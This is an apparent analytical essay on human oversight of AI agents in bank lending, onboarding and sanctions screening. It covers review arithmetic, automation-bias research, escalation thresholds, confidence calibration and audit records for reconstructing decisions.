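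The February draft of AMLA's *RTS on customer due diligence* (2026) gave asylum seekers and homeless people as examples of people who cannot produce the usual documents, and let banks obtain the necessary information by other credible means. An agent that treats a missing passport as a failed check would refuse people the draft was meant to help.

The regulation's preamble also warns banks not to refuse customers or change the checks on them solely because of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or religion, that has no bearing on the risk. An agent that marks a deposit as foreign because the sender has an Arabic name, as several models did in *MortarBench*, could lead a bank to do much the same.

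Banks that share information could spread one agent's mistake. The European Union's regulation allows them to share AI-generated information within formal partnerships only if humans adequately oversaw the process that produced it. A bank that receives a warning must assess it before acting on it. If the bank then refuses the customer, its records must show where the warning came from.

If the bank has to keep its reasons secret, an individual can ask the data protection authority to check whether the bank handled their data lawfully. The authority can share the result without revealing a suspicion report.

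US law gives people no general right to a bank account. If a bank refuses an individual because of a consumer report, such as one listing accounts that other banks closed, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles that person to a notice and a chance to dispute errors in the report. An August 2025 executive order directed regulators to act against refusals on political or religious grounds, but it does not help someone whom an agent has mistaken for a person on a sanctions list.

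From 1 January 2027, California's regulations on automated decisions will cover deposit and checking accounts as well as loans. The exemption for loans also applies to these accounts, so the regulations may mainly help people who apply for a business account in their own name.

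## Do human reviewers catch the agent's mistakes?

Reviewers catch some of an agent's mistakes, but they also overturn some of its correct recommendations. If the agent is usually right, reviewers can easily introduce more errors than they correct. In a European Commission experiment, bankers and recruiters followed discriminatory advice as often as fair advice, even though the researchers had told them which kind they were getting.

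### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an agent makes recommendations on 10,000 cases and gets 400 wrong. Human reviewers then check every case. They correct 30% of the wrong recommendations, which leaves 280 errors, but they also overturn 2% of the 9,600 right ones, which adds 192. The review raises the total number of errors from 400 to 472.

Let *e* be the agent's error rate, *c* the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct, and *s* the share of right ones that they spoil. With two possible verdicts, the error rate after review is

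*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*.

Review reduces errors only if *c*/*s* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*, where *c* is the share of the agent's mistakes that reviewers correct, *s* is the share of its right answers that they change to wrong ones, and *e* is the agent's error rate. For an agent that is wrong 4% of the time, *c*/*s* must be greater than 24. Reviewers who correct 30% of its mistakes therefore reduce errors only if they change fewer than 1.25% of its right answers to wrong ones. If they change 2%, they need to correct more than 48% of its mistakes.

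Reviewers who improve a poor agent's results can worsen a good agent's. The table keeps *c* at 30% and *s* at 2%.

| Agent's errors in 10,000 cases | Errors after review |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 880 |
| 625 | 625 |
| 400 | 472 |
| 100 | 268 |

A bank that upgrades its agent and leaves the review process alone may lose part of the improvement.

Put more simply, more than half of the overrides must be right. In the example, only 120 of 312 are. A bank doesn't need to know the agent's error rate to estimate this share. It can ask a senior underwriter to decide a sample of the overridden cases without seeing the agent's or the reviewer's decision.

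The value of human review depends on what each error costs as well as how many errors there are. In the earlier made-up example, a bad loan costs the bank $35,000 and a wrongly refused borrower costs it $5,000. If the reviewers' 120 corrections all stop bad loans and their 192 mistakes all turn away good borrowers, the bank saves $4.2 million and loses $960,000. If the corrections all restore good borrowers and the mistakes all approve bad loans, it saves $600,000 and loses $6.7 million. These figures exclude the reviewers' pay and the borrowers' own losses.

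### Why a low override rate proves nothing

Managers often watch the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, because it is easy to measure. These three invented banks all have an override rate of 1%.

| Agent's errors in 10,000 cases | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| 400 | 4 | 96 | 492 |

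Reviewers at the first bank catch every error and overturn no correct decisions. Reviewers at the second miss nine errors in ten, and those at the third do no better than if they overturned cases at random. All three banks have the same override rate, so that rate doesn't show how well reviewers catch errors, and neither would a higher one.

This difficulty also matters legally, because a bank may have to show that its reviewers do not simply defer to the agent. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, points out that undue influence is hard to prove when nobody knows what the unbiased decision would have been. In hiring, for example, it is unclear whether an employer's reviewers must accept the software provider's idea of fairness. The analysis suggests that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now, although errors of fact are easier to prove.

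### Bankers with fair and unfair advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested professionals in Germany and Italy. The researchers work mainly at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service.

The researchers began with 528 members of the public, who played the applicants. Each added up numbers for five minutes, as a measure of effort, and played a lending game. In it, they received a loan worth €4.30, which was then tripled, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train statistical models that predicted who would work hard or repay well. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which the "generic" ones used.

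In the study, 1,411 professionals, half from banking and half from human resources, each made 12 choices between two applicants. 460 participants decided alone, 474 had a fair model and 477 had a generic one. The screen showed six facts about each applicant, with the model's grade for each fact and an overall grade. As an incentive, bankers earned the amount that one of their chosen borrowers had repaid. The researchers told people using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

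That warning made no measurable difference to how often people took the advice, which was not very often with or without it. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The professionals earned no more with a model than without one, though most would have earned significantly more by always following it.

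The advice still changed who got chosen. Professionals deciding alone favoured women. That preference disappeared when they had advice from the fair models, and with advice from the generic models, which favoured men, they discriminated against women. The generic models also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair models did not reduce bias by nationality. This is compatible with the low rate of agreement, because a small influence in the same direction across 5,724 choices changes the overall result.

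Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion (reluctance to take a machine's advice) rather than automation bias (agreeing with it too readily). A bank that guards only against automation bias could therefore make its reviews worse by encouraging reviewers to disagree.

The experiment is weaker evidence on whether an underwriter would catch an agent's factual mistakes. Participants had six facts and no documents, so they could not check for errors such as a misread invoice. The stakes were a few euros, and the advice came from a simple statistical model. A language-model agent's two-page memo might be more persuasive than a row of plus and minus signs.

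### Other evidence on loans, explanations and language models

People are also poor at judging when to rely on a score. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen had online participants use a risk score to help predict loan repayment and the behaviour of criminal defendants. The participants could not reliably judge the score's accuracy or their own, and they did not rely on the score more when it performed better. They were members of the public, and trained underwriters might do better, although the Commission's results with bankers give little reason to expect it.

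Research on automation bias began with pilots and the operators of industrial plants. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed it in 2010 and described how people follow a machine's wrong advice and miss problems it fails to flag. Both experts and beginners made these errors, and training and instructions did not prevent them. People monitored the machine less well when other tasks competed for their attention, as they do for an analyst with a long queue of alerts.

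Asking the agent to explain its answers may not help reviewers catch mistakes, because explanations can make people trust an answer more without making them better at judging whether it is right. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made participants more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. The participants judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions. The Commission's professionals also saw how each fact had affected the grade, but every model came with these explanations, so the experiment cannot isolate their effect. A page reference that a reviewer can check in ten seconds is probably more useful than a fluent paragraph, which may not reflect how the agent reached its answer.

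In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen CVs with and without simulated recommendations of the kind a language model might give. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time.

That looks like the opposite of the Commission's result. It is hard to say why, because the tasks differed in many ways, but prior opinions may partly explain it. Gaudeul and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people relied on advice when it supported what they already believed. If so, review is weakest where the agent and the reviewer share a prejudice. For example, an analyst who already distrusts payments from people with Arabic names is unlikely to correct an agent that marks them as foreign.

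The broadest evidence comes from Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, who in 2024 pooled the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. The experiments predate current agents, so the AI is more often the better one now.

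### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that laws requiring a human reviewer can do harm. Green examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them passed or proposed laws. Green writes that most of the research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require, and that by assuming they can, the policies make it acceptable to use faulty algorithms. The agency and its vendor can point to the human reviewer, and a junior employee takes the blame when something goes wrong.

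For example, a bank whose agent is too inaccurate to refuse loans alone might add an underwriter who has four minutes to review each file. The agent's error rate would be the same, but the compliance department could now describe the review as a safeguard, and the underwriter would have signed every refusal.

Green would keep human review, but he proposes requiring an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the case before the agency could start. Private banks have no close equivalent to public approval, though a board or a supervisor could play a similar part. The demand for evidence applies directly to banks, so a bank that has never measured how many errors its reviewers catch should not count them as a safeguard.

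Defenders of review reply that people do contribute when the task suits them. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. With the flood bill, for example, an underwriter can ring the bakery and ask whether the drains have been fixed. This fits the combined experiments. A reviewer who knows or can find out something the agent doesn't has a much better chance of improving the decision than one who rereads the same file faster. So I think the disagreement with Green comes mostly from how review is usually done.

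### Accountability instead of a human in each decision

Some financial regulators also doubt that checking individual outputs is enough. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 21 May 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which sets global standards, considered overall accountability more important. On this view, a firm should make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as it would for a process without AI. Another version of the article names Iosco, the international body of securities regulators, instead of the FSB, so the FSB's part is uncertain.

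The Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden made its position clearer in a speech on 30 June, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that it was probably unrealistic to have a person check everything agents do, and that governance and accountability frameworks may have to become more sophisticated. She was discussing trading and payments, where agents may act far faster than people can. By contrast, a loan decision that takes two weeks leaves plenty of time for a person to read the file.

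Firms had made a similar case at meetings with the Bank of England in late 2025, where several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what AI systems may do (Bank of England, 2026). Firms have a financial interest in this question because human reviewers are expensive.

The Financial Stability Board's (FSB's) own documents give people a larger role than the May report suggests. In its draft guidance of June 2026, the FSB called real-time human monitoring of agents impractical at scale, but listed human approval of every decision as an option where accuracy matters more than speed. In the final version, published on 15 October, it asked for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and for clear triggers that make an agent seek approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped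 a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees". The European Banking Authority was meeting national authorities to make sure bankers adequately oversee work done by AI, Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs' AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reported.

Making an executive accountable for the agent's mistakes gives someone with a budget a reason to find out how many get through. The executive will not notice individual errors, such as an extra zero in the bakery's flood bill, and accountability cannot replace a reviewer where the law requires one.

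### Designing the reviewer's task

In its draft, the FSB asks firms to reward good oversight decisions, track overrides and assess whether reviewers are effective. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the Commission's experiment, also suggests giving reviewers guidance on when to override and feedback on their own performance and biases. Several more specific changes could help, though most of the evidence for them comes from outside banking.

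Reviewers can record their own verdict before they see the agent's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that designs like this, which force people to think before accepting advice, reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, although participants liked the most effective designs least.

The gain depends on how the bank settles disagreements between the agent and the underwriter. Suppose the agent is wrong in 400 of 10,000 cases, underwriters working alone are wrong in 10%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 1,320 cases and both be wrong on 40. If a second underwriter settles 90% of the disagreements correctly, 172 errors remain. The second underwriter must settle about 73% correctly just to match the agent alone, because the agent is right in 960 of the 1,320 disagreements. Files that confuse everyone will push shared errors above 40. Having underwriters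 judge every file independently also saves the bank no reading time, so this approach suits a sample or the largest loans better than the whole queue.

The bank can measure *c* directly by planting cases with a known mistake, such as a repaid car loan still counted as a debt, and checking how many the reviewers catch. Planting mistakes may also keep reviewers alert, because people are bad at finding rare things. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched for tools in images resembling scanned luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

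A test with 50 planted errors gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch mistakes. If they catch 15, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%. The planted errors should resemble those the agent really makes, and the bank has to remove these cases before a customer receives a false decision. The test also needs correct cases, or reviewers could score well by rejecting everything.

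The time available per case limits what reviewers can catch. An analyst with seven working hours can spend ten minutes on each of 42 files. A target of 100 files cuts that to about four minutes, which is not enough to compare a year of bank statements with a set of accounts. Logs will show that a reviewer approved a 60-page file after 20 seconds, but not whether someone who kept it open for ten minutes was reading it.

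Many review systems require a written reason for overriding the agent but not for agreeing with it, which makes agreeing easier. Requiring a reason in both cases removes that difference. This has some support from Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000), who found that people made fewer automation errors in a simulated flight task when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. The reason should include a detail that only someone who opened the file would know, such as "bank statement shows last car payment in March". Otherwise reviewers will soon paste in the same sentence each time or ask a language model to write it.

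Authority to overrule the agent is of little use if using it hurts a reviewer's career. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the Commission's participants described their role as representing their employer's perspective, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A bank can leave overrides out of productivity targets and require a manager who reverses one to give a written reason. However, the same experiment shows that people who feel free to overrule good advice will do so. The bank should therefore protect reviewers' right to disagree, but also check a sample of their overrides and tell them which were right. The participants said they lacked this kind of feedback.

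Rotating reviewers between work with and without the agent addresses the gradual loss of skill among people who only check a machine's work. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which the doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the drop. A bank could have each underwriter decide files without the agent one day a week. It could also use those files to measure how often the underwriters are wrong on their own, which it needs to know before it can judge whether their disagreements with the agent improve decisions.

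## Which cases should go to a human?

A case should go to a human when the expected loss that review would prevent exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time and likely mistakes. A small loan therefore needs review only when the agent has a real chance of being wrong, while a possible sanctions match can justify review even when that chance is tiny. Selecting cases by the agent's stated confidence misses the errors it makes with high confidence, so a bank also has to check random samples of the cases the agent closed without human review.

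### Six ways to divide the work

| Cases a person reviews | What gets through |
|---|---|
| All cases | Errors that reviewers overlook, plus new ones they introduce |
| All refusals | Bad loans and criminal customers that the agent accepts |
| Cases above an amount or risk class | Small errors that repeat, and risky cases the agent puts in the wrong class |
| Cases where the agent is unsure | Errors the agent makes confidently |
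| Cases where two systems disagree | Errors that both systems make |
| A random sample | Nearly all errors outside the sample, although it shows how common they are |

Most banks will need to combine several rules for sending cases to a human. A limit on loan size would send the bakery's $100,000 application to an underwriter, but it would not stop an agent from wrongly approving 1,000 loans of $2,000 each, which would put 20 times as much money at risk.

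### A rule from costs

Let *p* be the probability that the agent's verdict on a case is wrong, and *L* the loss if the wrong verdict stands. A review costs *k* in time. The reviewer corrects a wrong verdict with probability *c* and spoils a right one with probability *s*, which causes a loss *M*. Review pays when

*pcL* > *k* + (1 − *p*)*sM*,

or, solving for *p*, when

*p* > (*k* + *sM*) / (*cL* + *sM*).

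If reviewers never made mistakes, the threshold would be *k*/*L*. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold minimizes cost when the agent knows its own chance of being right. The threshold is higher when reviewers can make mistakes.

Suppose an agent wants to approve a $5,000 loan. A wrong approval costs the lender $2,000 on average, wrongly refusing a good borrower costs it $300, and a 20-minute review costs $20. With reviewers who correct 30% of wrong verdicts and spoil 2% of right ones, as in the earlier example, the threshold is

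(20 + 0.02 × 300) / (0.3 × 2,000 + 0.02 × 300) = 26 / 606 = 4.3%.

Now suppose an agent proposes closing a sanctions alert as a false match. Missing a listed person costs the bank $1 million, a review costs $10, and an unnecessary investigation costs $100. With the same reviewers, the threshold for human review is 12 / 300,002, or about 1 in 25,000. That is roughly 1,000 times lower than the loan threshold, mainly because the error costs 500 times as much.

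A person may not need to read every alert, because genuine matches are rare. In the earlier example of 100,000 alerts, 100 of which were genuine, the agent closed about 96,000 and missed one listed person. The average chance of error per closed alert was therefore about 1 in 96,000, which is below the threshold. Reviewing all the closed alerts would cost about $1.15 million and prevent an expected loss of $300,000. If one alert in 100 were genuine, the agent would miss about ten people, and reviewing every closure would save more than it cost. Even in the original example, a person should review the closures that carry far more risk than average, such as those where the birth dates nearly match. The $1 million assumed loss from a missed match is also a guess, and a bank may decide not to treat a sanctions breach like any other cost.

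The formula also shows why a lender may review too few of its refusals. If the agent recommends refusing the $5,000 loan, a wrong refusal costs the lender only $300, while wrongly reversing a correct one costs $2,000. The threshold rises to 46%, so the lender would almost never pay for a review. Including the applicant's loss of $1,500 lowers the threshold to 10%. Laws that entitle applicants to a review partly correct for this difference.

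When reviewers are short of time, the bank can rank cases by how much it expects a review to save and work down the list. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) presents a method that also chooses which analyst should get each case, based on each analyst's workload and likely errors. In simulated fraud detection with nine analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

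### What "90% sure" is worth

The cost rule requires a value for *p*, and the obvious source is the agent's stated confidence. Like an estimated probability of default, that confidence should be calibrated, so that the agent is right in nine out of ten cases it marks 90% sure. It should also tend to be higher for the cases the agent gets right than for those it gets wrong. An agent that marks every case 90% sure and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which cases to review.

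A bank can correct poor calibration by adjusting the scores to match past results. Singh and Rezaeimanesh (2026), in *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets*, point out that an adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order cannot improve the ranking. A bank that always refers the 20% of cases with the lowest confidence scores will therefore refer the same ones as before. The adjustment does matter when the bank uses a fixed cut-off, such as the 4.3% threshold for the loan.

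The table shows an invented set of 10,000 small loans that an agent recommends approving, 400 of them wrongly. The figures in the last two columns apply if the agent alone handles all the cases in that row and the rows above it.

| Agent's confidence | Cases | Errors | Share automated | Error rate in automated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 5,000 | 50 | 50% | 1.0% |
| High | 3,000 | 90 | 80% | 1.8% |
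| Medium | 1,500 | 150 | 95% | 3.1% |
| Low | 500 | 110 | 100% | 4.0% |

The risk–coverage curve plots the last column against the one before it. With a better ranking, the curve stays low for longer as the share of automated cases grows.

In the two lower groups, the agent is wrong 10% and 22% of the time, well above 4.3%, so the lender refers those 2,000 cases to reviewers. The reviewers correct 78 of the 260 errors there and change about 35 right answers to wrong ones. That leaves 357 errors across all 10,000 cases. When the same reviewers checked every case in the earlier example, the number of errors rose from 400 to 472.

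An agent's stated confidence is a limited guide to whether its verdict is right. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits, which resemble underwriting because the agent reads a long record, applies a written standard and gives a verdict with a stated confidence. Depending on the system, a randomly chosen right verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 56% to 71% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for guessing.

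Those differences affect how much people must review. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of the audits and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%, assuming reviewers are right 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and the selection procedure found no acceptable cut-off other than sending every case to a person.

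There is less evidence from finance. In *MortarBench*, six of the seven models had better results when the items they were less sure of were dropped. Singh and Rezaeimanesh asked two small open models to predict share-price movements from news, and found that the models' confidence did little to separate right predictions from wrong ones. Share prices are very hard to predict, so that result is weak evidence about whether confidence is useful when a model reads a loan file.

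DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict recorded decisions, including whether LendingClub approved a loan. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of 304 comparisons. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) also found overconfidence on average across 11 models, mostly on hard tasks, and underconfidence on the easiest ones.

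A bank should have the model report its confidence and ordinary software apply the escalation threshold, which is safer than letting the model decide when to escalate. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests, GPT-5-mini escalated half its cases when the expected accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so at 91%, and nobody had chosen either threshold. Telling GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as a review, and letting it reason for longer, raised the share of cost-optimal choices from 64.7% to 87.1%. But *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models did not abstain more as the penalty for errors rose, even though their confidence stayed as informative as before.

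### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A method called conformal risk control sets a cut-off without assuming that the agent's confidence is calibrated. *CORA* (2026) applies it to agents that operate phone apps, and a bank could use the same steps.

The bank takes, say, 1,000 past cases with known right answers and records the agent's confidence on each. For every possible cut-off, it counts the cases that the agent would have closed alone and got wrong. To keep such errors to 1% of all cases, it chooses the lowest cut-off for which

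(errors + 1) / (1,000 + 1) ≤ 0.01,

which allows nine errors. The guarantee is that, on average, the agent will wrongly close at most 1% of all future cases. If its confidence ranks cases badly, the guarantee still holds, but people have to review more of them.

A lender might instead want to limit the error rate among only the cases the agent closes. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of cases that any method must refer to reach such a target. With an overall error rate *e* and a target *a* below it, that share is

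(*e* − *a*) / (1 − *a*).

For the 10,000 loans, with *e* at 4% and *a* at 1%, the lender must refer at least 3%. Referring only 3% would be enough only if the agent's least confident cases were all errors. In the table, the lender has to refer 50% to get the error rate down to 1%, because the agent's confidence doesn't perfectly separate its errors from its correct decisions.

These guarantees hold only if future cases resemble past ones. When Kotte set thresholds using one dataset and applied them to another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 trials. Kotte tested open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on general tasks such as extracting names, but a bank would have the same problem if it set a threshold using salaried applicants and then applied it to small businesses. A new version of the model also requires a new threshold.

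A simpler safeguard is to choose the cut-off on one set of cases and test it on another. Chatrath and colleagues did this with a safety margin of five percentage points. GLM-5.2 appeared to reach the 76% target with people reviewing 10.9% of audits. It scored 76.2% on the second set, but the lower end of the uncertainty range was 72.5%, so it failed the test.

### Errors the agent makes confidently

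An agent can report doubt only if something in its processing signals that its answer may be wrong. In *MortarBench*, Gemini assumed that every wire transfer was international. A model that makes this assumption may be as confident about a domestic wire as a foreign one. Even if the lender referred files to a human at much lower levels of doubt, the file with the domestic wire might still not reach one.

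Running the agent several times and checking whether its answers agree has the same limit. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed results in which GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. In 77% of the results, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 is an old model and newer ones get more of these questions right, but agreement still shows only how stable the answer is.

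A second model can expose some confident errors. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that models disagreed more on wrong answers than on right ones, even where a single model gave nearly the same answer each time. But models also share mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same developer or were more accurate. If a second model repeats half of an agent's 400 errors, comparing their verdicts can reveal at most the other 200.

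When a bank gets a second opinion from another model, disagreement is more useful for choosing which cases a person should review than for choosing the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so if a person had reviewed every question on which the models disagreed, at most 1.6% could have had a wrong answer that escaped review. That person would probably have had many questions to review.

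The second system doesn't have to be a language model. A program that compares birth dates or recomputes debt coverage is unlikely to make the same mistakes as an agent. Software can also check whether the agent's verdict fits the agent's own findings. In Huyut's sanctions test, Qwen's model cleared 17 listed people after correctly finding that the name and date could match. Huyut notes that an automatic consistency check could catch such contradictions at no cost.

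### Checking the cases the agent closed alone

To estimate how many errors get through, the bank has to review cases it would not otherwise refer to a human. Huyut recommends sampling cleared alerts rather than escalated ones, since investigators will see the escalated ones anyway.

If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random cases is (1 − *r*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. A bank that finds no errors in 300 random cases can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. One error in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

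That is useful for small loans but far too imprecise for sanctions alerts. Showing that fewer than 1 in 25,000 closures are wrong would take about 75,000 cases without an error. A bank can learn more by also testing the agent on alerts known to be genuine, as Huyut did. Even so, the date-checking program missed none of 1,097 listed people, and that only shows that it misses fewer than about 0.3%.

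The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error in the sample. If they notice only 30% of errors, 300 cases in which they find none support an upper bound of 3.3% on the error rate. Sampled cases therefore need a slower check than cases in the daily queue, preferably by someone who hasn't seen the agent's verdict.

A bank finds more errors if it samples more heavily where they are likely, but it then has to weight the results. Suppose an agent closes 9,000 low-risk cases and 1,000 risky ones, and the bank checks 200 from each group.

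| Group | Cases closed | Checked | Errors found | Error rate | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 9,000 | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 45 |
| Risky | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 10% | 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 21 | | 145 |

Dividing the 21 errors by the 400 sampled cases gives 5.25%, which is much too high because risky cases make up half the sample but only a tenth of the closures. The weighted estimate is 145 errors in 10,000 closures, or 1.45%. A simple random sample of 400 would have included only about 40 risky cases and perhaps four of their errors, too few to study. However, sampling risky cases more heavily makes the estimate for the low-risk group less precise. That estimate depends on one error, and the true number of errors in the group could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to about 250.

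### Letting the agent approve but not refuse

A lender can let the agent approve clear applications alone and have people decide the rest. This fits the law, because most rights to a human decision or a statement of reasons apply when the lender refuses credit or offers worse terms. It also makes the agent's errors easier to find, because only approved loans leave a repayment record. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) describes the same problem in fraud detection, where a company may learn that a purchase was fraudulent only if it approved the purchase.

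The arrangement still needs a limit on loan size and a random check of approvals, since a wrong approval usually costs the lender more than a wrong refusal and may leave the borrower with a debt they can't repay. The lender should also compare how often each group of applicants gets an instant approval. An agent that approves some groups less readily would make more of their members wait for a human reviewer, even if the reviewers treated everyone alike.

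In onboarding, a wrong acceptance is usually more serious than a wrong rejection, and it may never be discovered, so the bank can't rely on later losses to reveal its mistakes as a lender can. In the EU, automatic acceptance would also probably conflict with Article 76 from July 2027.

For sanctions alerts, the safer arrangement is the reverse of the one for loans. The agent can escalate an alert alone, but closing one requires a person or a fixed rule, such as one that dismisses matches with birth dates decades apart. This saves less work, because most alerts are false and closing them is most of the job. The bank also can't let the agent refuse everyone it has doubts about, because an innocent customer whose name resembles one on a sanctions list could then lose an account without anyone having looked at the file.

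## What record lets a decision be reconstructed later?

To reconstruct a decision, a bank needs a record of everything the agent received, requested and passed on, and of what the human reviewer did, all filed under one case number. With that record, the bank can show what it decided and check most of the reasons. To run the process again, it also needs the original model, which it usually can't keep if the model is hosted.

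Suppose an examiner reviews the bakery's loan application, which the bank refused six months ago, and may want to know what the bank decided, why, and whether it can run the process again. The refusal letter shows the decision. To establish why the bank refused, the examiner needs the facts and rules behind the refusal and some evidence that they influenced it, because an agent can give a plausible reason that had no effect on the decision. To rerun the process, the bank needs the same model, settings and data it used that day. A bank may be able to reproduce an agent's verdict exactly without knowing what caused it, or have good evidence of its reasons but be unable to rerun the case.

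### The verifiability gap

Han uses the term "verifiability gap" for the shortfall between the evidence that an agent's authority demands and the evidence the bank has kept. In words, the gap is the verification required minus the verification available, or zero if the bank has enough. In symbols, for a decision *d* and an audit *q*,

*G*(*d*,*q*) = max(0, *ρ*(*A*) − *V*).

*A* is the authority the agent exercised, *ρ*(*A*) is the verification that authority requires, and *V* is the verification the stored evidence can provide. When the agent decides more on its own, the record needs to contain more evidence of how it reached the decision. The audit also matters because it determines who is examining the decision, what standard of proof applies and how much time has passed.

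A bank can close the gap by giving the agent less authority, keeping better evidence of its reasons, or preserving the means to rerun the case. Han points out that the bank largely controls the evidence of reasons, while a rerun often depends on an outside provider. The formula is more useful for organising these choices than for measuring the gap, because authority and evidence have no common unit and Han's studies don't calculate the gap for any actual decision.

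Han also offers a version in bits, which shows why a large archive can be useless:

*G* = max(0, *H*(*T* | *Y*) − *H*(*B*)).

*H*(*T* | *Y*) is the uncertainty about the process *T* that remains for someone who knows only the verdict *Y*, and *H*(*B*) is the amount of information in the stored record *B*. Suppose the agent could have reached its refusal by eight equally likely routes, such as low coverage or a missed payment. An examiner needs log₂ 8 = 3 bits to identify the route, so a three-bit code for it would be enough. If the bank instead stored a million bits of server timings, the gap would be zero by this formula, but the examiner would know no more about the route. As Han acknowledges, a zero gap is necessary for reconstruction but not sufficient. The better measure is the uncertainty left after reading the record, *H*(*T* | *Y*, *B*), which is zero with the code and still 3 bits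 with the timings.

How the bank organises the record also affects whether a decision can be reconstructed. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) reports a test on 44 runs of a system that develops trading strategies. A language model acting as auditor had to find specified pieces of evidence with a fixed number of lookups. When the files were linked and sorted by stage of work, it found all the evidence, and all 44 decisions could be replayed. When the same files were unsorted, it found 43.2% of the evidence, and no decision could be replayed. A person with unlimited time and lookups might do better, but examiners also have limited time.

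### One refused loan, written out

In this invented record, the bank refuses the bakery because it finds no proof that the bakery paid the $4,000 flood bill. The last column shows which of the examiner's questions each item helps answer.

| Item | Entry | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | L-20417, attached to every entry below | All three |
| Application | Version 2, received 3 November 2026, for $100,000; version 1 asked for $120,000 | What |
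| Documents | Accounts, tax returns, 12 bank statements, lease and flood invoice, each with its hash | Why, rerun |
| Policy | Version 7.3; minimum coverage 1.25; one-off costs need proof of payment | Why, rerun |
| Model and software | Exact model release and version of the agent software | Rerun |
| Settings | Reasoning level and length limit, as sent to the provider | Rerun |
| Prompts | Full instructions and all text the software added | Why, rerun |
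| Tool calls and replies | Complete credit report; search of bank statements for a $4,000 payment, no match | Why, rerun |
| Handoffs | Document agent to cash-flow agent: $62,000 available, flood bill unconfirmed | Why, rerun |
| Draft recommendation | Refer: coverage is 1.22, or 1.30 with the flood bill added back | Why |
| Final recommendation | Refuse: coverage is 1.22 | What, why |
| Reviewer | Underwriter 118, authorised to decide loans up to $150,000 | What |
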